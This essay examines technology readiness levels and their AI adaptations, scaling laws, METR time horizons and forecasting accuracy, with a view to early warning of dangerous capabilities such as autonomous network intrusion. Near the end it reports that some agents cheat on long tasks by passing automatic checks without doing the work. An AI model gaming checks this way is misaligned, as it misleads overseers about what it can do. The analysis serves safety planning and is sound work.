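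Disagreements over scores also tend to reflect people's interests. An engineering manager at John Deere said that, when a company uses TRLs to choose between technologies, the person who favors one "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". This bias is hard to avoid with complex technologies, because the person leading development may be the only one who understands the details. GAO has heard anecdotal reports that program managers and developers influenced ratings to meet budgets or schedules. Their employers judge them partly on whether they deliver on time, so an honest low score can hurt their careers. GAO gives no count, and anecdotes can't establish how common such cases are.

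The usual repair is an independent assessment team. Some agencies also use a *TRL calculator*, which computes a score from the answers to a standard set of questions. The Air Force and the Department of Energy have each developed one. Supporters like that everyone has to answer the same questions. Critics told GAO that assessors may tick boxes instead of thinking about the evidence. A calculator can make a weak judgment look precise, since an optimistic "yes" produces the same score as a "yes" based on a thorough test.

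Some researchers have also tried to automate the scoring by using computers to classify technical documents. Others have built Bayesian networks, which combine several pieces of uncertain evidence into a probability, to check TRLs and integration readiness levels. These methods could reduce disagreement between assessors who have the same documents, but they can't easily correct for a contractor who leaves failed tests out of the report.

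### Technologies left off the list

In 2015 the Navy assessed the technologies for its Columbia-class submarines, 12 nuclear-armed boats that it expected to cost $126 billion. Two years later GAO found that the Navy had not identified several technologies as critical. Congress therefore may not have had full information about the risk as it committed more and more money. Technologies that still needed development and testing in 2017 included the submarine's electric power system and its nuclear reactor.

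By 2026 the program estimated that the first submarine was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Late deliveries of large sections and equipment explain much of that delay, so the delay is weak evidence about the original list. But Congress would have been misinformed even if every score in the Navy's assessment was correct.

GAO counted 11 middle-tier programs that had started since 2018 without identifying their critical technologies. DoD designated the XM30, an Army armored infantry vehicle, as a middle-tier program in 2018. The Army did not identify the vehicle's critical technologies until seven years later, and then rated several immature.

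Companies can avoid choosing which components to score by scoring them all, as some in the oil industry do. A consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that the resulting spreadsheets include every nut and bolt. Few managers can use such spreadsheets well. An engineer at Bombardier admitted that the company generated lists of TRLs "and then pretty much use them listlessly".

Raytheon keeps a shorter list but rechecks it when a design change introduces new parts or methods. GAO suggests adding "watch items", which are not critical now but could become so if the design changes. Both repairs are sensible and take little effort, but they still depend on somebody recognizing that a part might matter. The planners of Strategic Computing could have scored every component of their self-driving vehicle without learning that they needed neural networks and far more computing power.

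### Detecting a capability instead of buying one

The repairs proposed for readiness scoring mostly protect buyers from the expensive mistake of believing that an immature technology is ready. When the aim is early warning of dangerous capabilities, the more serious mistake is believing that a nearly ready capability is far away, so the value of these repairs changes.

For someone monitoring a technology's progress, the worst defect of readiness scores is that they don't measure how hard the remaining work is. The BP valves caused unnecessary worry because their low score didn't show how little work remained. If those valves had been the last missing part of a weapon, an adversary who scored the weapon by its least ready part would have felt safe at TRL 3 and had almost no warning. Averages can mislead in the other direction, since a system readiness level of 0.85 may cause alarm about a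 project that still needs a discovery nobody can schedule.

Integration, the users' biggest complaint, sometimes matters less for dangerous AI capabilities. A navy needs a missile system that works almost every time, in any weather, with all its other equipment, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose a hacking system has a 5% chance of breaking into a given type of network on each attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. No agency would accept that system at a readiness gate, but the people defending those networks should already be worried. Reliability matters more in automating a long research project, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows unless the system catches it.

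The list of critical technologies is harder to write for a watcher than for a buyer, who has chosen a design and can ask the contractor what it contains. A watcher doesn't know which route a developer will take, or may be watching several developers on different routes. If the list omits a necessary technology, the capability looks closer than it is, which causes a false alarm. Including an unnecessary one is more dangerous, because the watcher may wait for progress on something a developer has found a way to avoid. Writing a list for each plausible route reduces that risk, but it can't cover a route that nobody outside the developer has thought of.

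A contractor gains from a high score if it brings in money, but an AI developer gains from a low one if a high score would bring expensive safeguards or a delay. The same company may want a high score to impress investors and a low one to reassure regulators. A low score is also easier to get, because TRLs depend on completed tests and a developer can choose not to run them. Independent reviewers would then have to run tests themselves instead of only checking the ones they were given.

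## Readiness scales adapted to artificial intelligence

Since 2019, researchers have adapted TRLs to AI many times, mostly for people who want to fund, buy or deploy an AI system. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) proposes nine levels for prompts, the written instructions people give a model. The new scales fix defects in TRLs, but most of the fixes do little to help someone judge how close a dangerous capability is.

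### The European Commission's charts

A robot vacuum cleaner is at TRL 9, since many homes already have one, but a robot that can do all the housework is still a research project. "Home cleaning robots" therefore can't have a single TRL. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the European Commission, divides each technology into layers of generality and scores each layer separately.

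Each layer must include the one before it. For home cleaning, the first layer is a robot that does one simple job, such as vacuuming. The second is a robot that does one job with varied objects, such as folding laundry, and the third is one that does many different chores. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues scored each layer by the most advanced system that any company or research team had, because competitors copy digital technology quickly. Sixteen specialists reviewed the scores. Where the evidence was unclear or people disagreed, the score became a range.

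They plotted the results for 12 technologies on *readiness-versus-generality charts*. These are the 2020 scores for five that had three layers:

| Technology | Narrowest layer | Middle layer | Broadest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Fixed knowledge of one field: 9 | Changing knowledge of one field: 5–9 | Broad knowledge and common sense: 1 |
| Learning by demonstration | Many examples, one field: 9 | Few examples, one field: 9 | Few examples, any field: 2 |
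| Virtual assistants | Set written questions: 9 | Spoken questions on many subjects: 7–9 | Open-ended conversation and initiative: 1–3 |
| Home cleaning robots | One simple job: 9 | One job with varied objects: 3 | Many chores: 1 |
| Negotiation agents | Similar agents, stable rules: 9 | Similar agents, complex rules: 3–5 | Varied agents, including people: 1–3 |

By definition, the scores can't rise from left to right, because a system that can do everything in a broad layer can also do everything in the narrower layers inside it. If *S*ₖ is the best TRL at layer *k*, then *S*ₖ ≥ *S*ₖ₊₁ for any system, so only the size of the drop is a finding about AI.

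The drops were large because engineers had often made narrow systems work by building in knowledge of one field. Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, for instance, can work out a formula from very few examples. It relies on a small programming language that its designers wrote for spreadsheets, and each new field needed a new language of this kind.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that a steep drop may mean that the next layer needs fundamental research, while a flat line at medium TRLs may mean that the main ideas exist and the remaining obstacles are ones such as safety and usability. This distinction is close to the question of whether a goal is a defined engineering problem. But they admit that the steepness depends on where they draw the layers, since dividing one layer into three can turn a steep drop into several smaller ones.

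### A forecast for learning by demonstration

Learning by demonstration is a good test of the charts because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made a clear forecast about it. A system in the broadest layer would reliably do a task in any field, such as work in a sales office, after seeing a few examples. In 2020 they found toy systems but no evidence beyond a formulated concept, so they assigned TRL 2. They expected no breakthrough to TRL 9 in the near term because people had worked on the problem for decades and it might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge. They added that such a system would transform the work of programmers. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) kept both the score and the forecast in the revised edition, *AI Watch*.

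The forecast was wrong, and the score was probably too low even when it was published. Seven months earlier, in May 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could pick up many tasks from a few written examples, including translation and simple arithmetic. By 2026 people routinely use models this way, including to build software. For tasks that people can describe in text, a fair score is now 9. The definition also covered systems that watch a video of office work and repeat it reliably, and their score may be lower.

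The advance came from models that learn to predict text, which also raised the scores of the top layers for expert systems and virtual assistants. The charts treat these as separate technologies with separate obstacles. Their low scores in 2020 had largely the same cause, although they looked like several independent reasons to think that general AI was far away.

The 2022 edition also added a chart for systems that generate pictures and sound. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put systems that could create any kind of artwork between TRL 1 and TRL 5. By the end of that year, anyone could use DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion to make pictures of almost anything they could describe.

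A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that a capability needs many more years of research. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that people were "still terribly bad at predicting" such things, and noted that Google had put a new language model, BERT, into its search engine in less than a year.

### Ten levels for machine learning

On the Commission's scale, as on NASA's, a technology normally climbs steadily from the laboratory to the market. Machine learning projects often go backward, because a model that does well on tidy research data may fail on real data. Alexander Lavin and colleagues allowed for this in their ten Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, published in 2022. The table draws on the comparison of these levels with ordinary TRLs in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026).

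| Level | What the team has |
|---|---|
| 0 | A theory, with no experiments |
| 1 | Early experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or simulations |
| 3 | Parts that work together, in code good enough for a prototype |
| 4 | Proof of concept on real data from the intended use |
| 5 | A model that works as part of a larger process, which people outside the research team have seen |
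| 6–7 | An application, first on its own and then connected to the systems around it |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its deployment tests |
| 9 | A system in use, with monitoring and a way to retrain it |

A team moves up only after a review, but it can also move down, which Lavin and colleagues call a *switchback*. Some switchbacks follow a surprise, such as a flaw that reviewers notice, and others are planned from the start. For example, a team may go from level 4 back to level 2 when real data shows that it needs to rethink the method, or from level 9 back to level 4 to improve a system already in use. Unlike a hardware TRL, a level on this scale can fall even if no one misjudged the earlier evidence.

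Level 9 requires monitoring because the world changes after training. A spam filter trained on last year's messages will gradually miss more of this year's spam.

This scale is most useful to the team doing the work. As Vasquez and colleagues point out, it relies on internal records that a public description of a project rarely includes. It also assumes that the team has chosen an application by level 4, but the developer of a frontier model may release it for thousands of uses without keeping a separate record for each.

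### Extra conditions for military AI

An AI system that recognizes targets may work well in a field trial, which is enough for TRL 7, and then fail in fog. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that AI failures are harder to anticipate than mechanical ones, so a successful demonstration is not enough. They propose that a military AI system also meet five conditions:

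- **Alignment:** it keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement, even in unfamiliar situations.
- **Justified confidence:** tests, including tests under stress, show that its error rate is acceptable for the mission.
- **Governance:** named people are responsible for it, monitor it and can shut it down.
- **Data readiness:** its training and test data represent the conditions of use. A drone's vision system that has seen only summer images would score badly for winter.
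- **Human readiness:** its operators know when to trust it and when to overrule it.

A bad result on one condition can block deployment, though commanders might accept a known shortfall if the need is urgent. Browne and Bailey cover only narrow military systems and rate no real ones. An earlier preprint, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), applied the same five conditions to hypothetical systems. According to Vasquez and colleagues, commercially mature systems at TRL 9 could score as low as 1 on the new scale. These ratings show that the two scales can disagree almost completely, but not how often they would disagree this much on real systems, because the rated systems were hypothetical.

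The five conditions are sensible for a buyer, but some would mislead someone watching for danger. An agent that ignores its operator's limits and breaks into other people's computers would fail on alignment and probably on governance, so it would count as unready, even though these failures make it more dangerous. The Commission's TRL 8 has a similar problem because it includes certification by regulators, which a criminal would not seek for a hacking tool. Justified confidence and data readiness are more relevant, since an attacker also wants a tool that works on the target's systems.

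### The automatic classifier of August 2026

Vasquez and colleagues merged the Commission's scale, the scale by Lavin and colleagues, and a third scale concerned with data and algorithms. They then built RAIL, a program that assigns one of nine levels to a written description of a project. One language model agent judges how realistic the tests were and proposes a level, *ℓ*. Six more agents each look for an admitted problem in one area, such as the quality or legality of the data. Each returns a cap, *c*, which is 9 if it finds no problem and 6 or 4 if it finds one. Ordinary code then calculates

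level = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*),

where *ρ* is 7 for a regulated use without certification and 9 otherwise. A final agent can lower the result but not raise it.

RAIL was tested on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution and compared with giving the same language model a whole scale in a single prompt. The single prompt produced an average score of 4.7 with the original TRLs and 6.2 with the Commission's version. Six of the ten theses reached TRL 7 on the Commission's version, one of them because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. On the merged scale, the single prompt averaged 4.7 and RAIL averaged 4.5.

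On the merged scale, RAIL gave two theses lower scores than the single prompt did. In one of these, the student had admitted that the real validation images were unbalanced between classes. RAIL's data-quality agent quoted that passage, which the single prompt had missed, and capped the score at 4. RAIL took 131 seconds per thesis, about six times as long as the single prompt's 22.

No experts had scored the theses, so the test can't establish which scores were right. With the same model and documents, changing from the original TRLs to the Commission's version raised the average score by 1.5 levels, which shows how much the wording of a scale matters. Juan Betancourt and colleagues had compared an earlier AI assistant with experts on eight prototypes. The assistant gave the same TRL as the experts for four prototypes and came within one level for three others.

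RAIL's results also depend on what developers choose to write down. It counts an unmentioned problem as neutral, so leaving out a fault can raise a project's score. For example, a developer who never mentions hacking would get no score for it.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which instead compare a system with people. An *Emerging* system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A *Competent* one matches at least the median skilled adult, an *Expert* one at least the 90th percentile and a *Virtuoso* one at least the 99th. A *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately. It rated the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman in the narrow category and ChatGPT as Emerging in the general one.

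The levels exclude deployment because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system off the market. ChatGPT was at TRL 9 as a product while it was at the lowest level for general ability, and a system kept in the laboratory could have a low TRL but high general ability. The levels therefore suit safety planning better than a product's TRL does, since someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

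The levels don't measure maturity. Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble tasks that people value, but the grade doesn't record how realistic the tests were. A percentile can also understate the danger. A hacking agent with the skill of a median professional would be rated only Competent, yet an attacker could run thousands of copies at once.

### Capabilities that nobody planned

A TRL presupposes that engineers have specified a component and a use for it. General training can produce a capability without anyone specifying either. In 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word on web pages. OpenAI had removed pages in other languages, but a little French had slipped through, and the model could translate French into English, though badly. No engineer had designed a translation component. An assessor who scored GPT-2 as a generator of English text would have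 had no reason to list translation as a critical technology.

Poor translation is harmless, but the same thing could happen with hacking. A developer might train a model to write better software and release it as a coding assistant. The assistant would be at TRL 9 once it had proved itself in ordinary use, even if nobody had tested whether it could break into a network. That rating would be correct for the product but would not measure how dangerous it was.

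This is a stronger objection than the complaint that assessors score AI badly. Better evidence or more honest assessors would make the coding assistant's score more accurate, but they wouldn't produce a score for hacking. Under Vasquez and colleagues' rule that *maturity is not inherited*, a project doesn't get a high level just because it uses a mature model. The rule would stop someone from assuming that the assistant is also at TRL 9 for hacking, but someone still has to think of scoring it for hacking.

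### Scoring a capability in a defined setting

Assessors should score the capability instead of the product. They would define a harmful task, the conditions in which an agent must perform it, and the tools and budget it may use. TRLs already allow this, which is why the infrared sensor had separate scores for use on the mast and on the missile. A model can likewise have one score as a coding assistant and another as a tool for breaking into networks.

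Similarly, US Executive Order 14409 creates a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

Suppose testers want to know whether a hypothetical agent can take over a computer network without human help. They choose two targets: a small clinic with old software and no security staff, and a bank whose security team watches for intruders. The readiness scores are adapted from the Department of Defense's definitions for software.

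| Latest evidence | Score for the clinic | Score for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploits single flaws in laboratory exercises | 3 | 3 |
| It carries out every step of an attack in a small practice network | 4 | 4 |
| It takes over a full-size copy of the clinic's network | 6 | 4 |
| It takes over a full-size copy of the bank's network while a security team tries to stop it | 6 | 6 |
| With the clinic's permission, it takes over the working network | 7 | 6 |
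| Criminals use it successfully against clinics | 9 | 6 |

The reply works quite well here because the agent's score does not depend on its success as a product, and outsiders can check the evidence. The third row also usefully shows that clinics should already be worried, even though the agent has not yet faced the defenders that make a bank count as a relevant environment.

The score depends heavily on how broadly someone defines the task. A developer who wanted a low score could define the capability as breaking into any well-defended network, and an agent that could already take over a clinic's network would still score TRL 4. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn of the opposite incentive in European research funding, where applicants who need a high TRL may solve a very narrow version of a problem. Safety planners should therefore score the capability in several settings, starting with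 the easiest one in which serious harm is possible.

A readiness scale for AI also needs a definition of success. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest requiring about 99% on a benchmark before the result counts toward a TRL, because a system that scores 70% may be useless for one kind of case. That threshold is reasonable for a product but far too strict for a hacking tool, since an attacker can keep trying.

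A failed test shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget. Testers should record these along with the score, and repeat the test when any of them improves.

Defined settings don't help with a capability that nobody has thought of. Testers can reduce the risk of missing one by trying a wide range of tasks and by looking into anything surprising that a model does in ordinary use. But they can't write a test for every harm, and they are most likely to leave out the least familiar ones.

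The score may jump even for a capability that testers know to look for. Moving up the levels usually takes years in a weapons program because engineers have to build a breadboard and then a prototype. A general model arrives with all its abilities at once. If the first hacking test of a new model uses the copy of the clinic's network and the agent succeeds, its score goes from nothing to TRL 6 in an afternoon. The previous model, one training run earlier, may have reached only TRL 4. To get an earlier warning, planners would have to predict how a model will perform before anyone has trained it.

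## How far AI capabilities can be predicted from inputs

An engineer can calculate how much weight a steel beam will carry before it is installed, with a margin of error that experience has shown to be right. This suggests a practical test: work is engineering if the people doing it can predict what a given investment will yield, with an error range that proves correct. If an AI developer gives 80% prediction ranges, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them.

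A developer can pass this test without a list of the remaining sub-problems if it has a reliable *production function*, the measured relation between inputs such as compute, data and labor and the capability they yield. The developer can then buy more of the inputs and expect the predicted capability, even if nobody understands how the model produces it.

Forecasters can use inputs to predict an average score over many tests fairly well a short way ahead. It is much harder to predict whether the next model will have a particular dangerous capability, and harder still to predict when some model will reach a threshold.

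### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. In its simplest form, the pretraining loss *L* depends on the compute *C* as

*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*ᵇ.

Here *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other part follows a *power law*, so every tenfold increase in compute divides it by the same number, 10ᵇ. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that some trends of this kind held over a more than ten-millionfold range.

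In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with two inputs, the number of weights *N* and the number of pieces of training text *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, scoring 67.5% to Gopher's 60%.

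If a developer always divides compute between weights and text in the best way, these constants imply that *b* is about 0.15. Starting from Chinchilla, more compute would then have these effects:

| Compute | Loss above the minimum | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 10 times as much | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.09 | 1.78 |

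The formula was useful, but its published error ranges were too narrow. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, refitted it to data they had reconstructed from a chart and got a minimum loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. They calculated that error ranges that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, and that Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

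### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In the best-known public test of such forecasts, from 2023, OpenAI predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction closely matched the actual loss.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which it expected to follow a power law. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI chose to plot and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest exercises.

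One other test that went against the trend required models to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of whether the person had won. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI's prediction of loss came close to what a structural engineer does. Its coding forecast is also impressive, but it covered exercises that small models already solved often enough for OpenAI to measure a trend. Safety planners mostly worry about tasks that small models always fail.

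### Why a low loss does not settle what a model can do

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose that predicting one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If more training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%, the overall loss falls by ln(90)/100,000, or about 0.000045. That drop is too small to notice on a loss curve, and a slight improvement at predicting sports reports could produce the same one.

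Scores on actual tasks often don't follow the loss neatly. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier scaling data and found that task scores closely fit a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Harmless-looking changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until they had about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. If hacking ability appeared the same way, testing small models would give no warning.

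Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows five imaginary generations of a model, each making half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Success on each step | Success on all 10 steps | Success on all 20 steps |
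|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 60% |

The first column improves steadily, but someone who tested only whole 20-step tasks would see almost no successes for two generations and then a sudden rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its progress looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

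Testing a model too few times can also hide progress. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time has about a 55% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. In 1,000 attempts, it would succeed about six times on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, but their argument is less reassuring than it sounds. A break-in that requires ten steps fails if the intruder completes only nine, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for such tasks. A smoother score, which gives credit for partial success, is useful for forecasting only if testers know the steps beforehand and can measure each one in weaker models. Finding such a score is much easier after an ability has appeared.

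In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models would gain an ability. They gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the results to predict when it would appear without the extra training. This worked for models with up to four times as much compute as the small ones. That is useful, but a developer may increase compute fourfold in a single new generation.

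### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

The older scaling laws cover only pretraining. In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one for reinforcement learning too. They measured *R*, the share of problems a model solves, and fitted the curve

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ).

*R*₀ is the share it solves at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which it has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, so progress is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off.

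Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours across their experiments (a GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour). In the largest, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and repeatedly tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later scores followed the curve closely.

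This forecast is much shorter than OpenAI's, since it covers only a doubling of compute. It may also be easy if the curve has begun to flatten. For example, a hypothetical model might start at 30%, have a ceiling of 61%, and make half its gain in the first 5,000 GPU-hours, with *B* = 1. It would solve 58% of the problems after 50,000 GPU-hours and just under 60% after 100,000. A forecast of no change between those two points would be wrong by less than two percentage points.

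The ceiling also depends on details that an outsider could miss. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely. Some training methods that looked better with little compute fell behind when more was used. A forecast for one training recipe may therefore be wrong once someone improves the recipe.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning without a run long enough to approach it. In its experiments, properties of the pretrained model did predict the early gains, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. But the paper could fit the full curve only for models with 20 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

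*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. When the researchers extended them to twice the compute, the forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but varied more for coding and planning, which are closer to what a hacking agent does.

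### Why an average is easier to predict

Forecast errors on separate tests partly cancel in an average. If the forecasts for 100 tests are each typically off by 20 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average will typically be off by 20/√100, or 2 points. Real errors are correlated, because one new method can improve many scores at once, so the error in the average is larger than this. Even so, a developer can predict next year's average score quite well and still be badly wrong about hacking ability.

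Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out in September 2024. After that, the best score on the index rose in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

A planner who extended the old trend line in mid-2024 would have been wrong within months, because a new method had more than doubled the slope. This matters for deciding whether AI progress is engineering, because a smooth trend may come from applying known methods or from a steady supply of unplanned discoveries. The two look the same on a chart until the discoveries speed up or stop.

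The industry's straight line also doesn't show differences between companies. In a November 2026 comment on the online thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Both explanations fit the data so far, but the trend line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development,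 while it may stay straight if nostalgebraist is right.

### The length of task that agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend for AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers run each agent six times on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes a person. With *H* as the 50% time horizon and *t* as the length of the task, the curve has the form

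chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)ˢ),

where *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *H* was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was 25 minutes. These figures imply that *s* is about 0.8, so on this curve GPT-5 has roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

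An attacker often can't turn a 26% chance of success into near certainty by retrying, because an agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. An attacker who can choose among many targets is better off, since the agent will succeed every time on some of them.

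The doubling time of METR's time horizons is steadier than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

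Measurement has also become harder as models have improved. By May 2026, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Some agents also cheat, for example by passing the automatic check without doing the work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, so cheating makes agents look better at long tasks than they are.

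On November 20, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

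Progress was weaker on work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The coding trend is therefore a poor guide to the parts of AI research that depend on judgment, but a better guide to hacking, where it is usually clear quickly whether an agent got in.

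### Published forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores for the following June. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, was 13%, and the best model scored 50%. The median forecast for MMLU was 57%, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests.

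Some expectations for AI progress in 2025 were too high. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published that April, had AI agents scoring 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by the end of August. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best score at that time was about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, more than three times GPT-5's.

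The next error was an underestimate. In January 2026, a METR researcher predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, less than three months after the previous model had reached five. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, the researcher then raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

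A working week is about 40 hours, so November's result is at the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks and had not measured every new model. But both forecasts came from someone who works on these measurements, and the revised one, made within two months of the first, was more than four times as high.

AI 2027 is harder to score because it was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Naam calculates that it implied task lengths, at 80% success, more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's in-house data. But Mowshowitz considers the speedup at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Such mixed results are a good reason to track each dangerous capability separately.

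### The falling cost of a given score

Once one developer has reached a capability, the cost of that capability is easier to predict than the next advance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

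In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast costs fall depends on the test and on how new the achievement is. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell by 66% a quarter when a score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. The initial rate would amount to a 75-fold fall if it lasted a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that costs fall faster at first because companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

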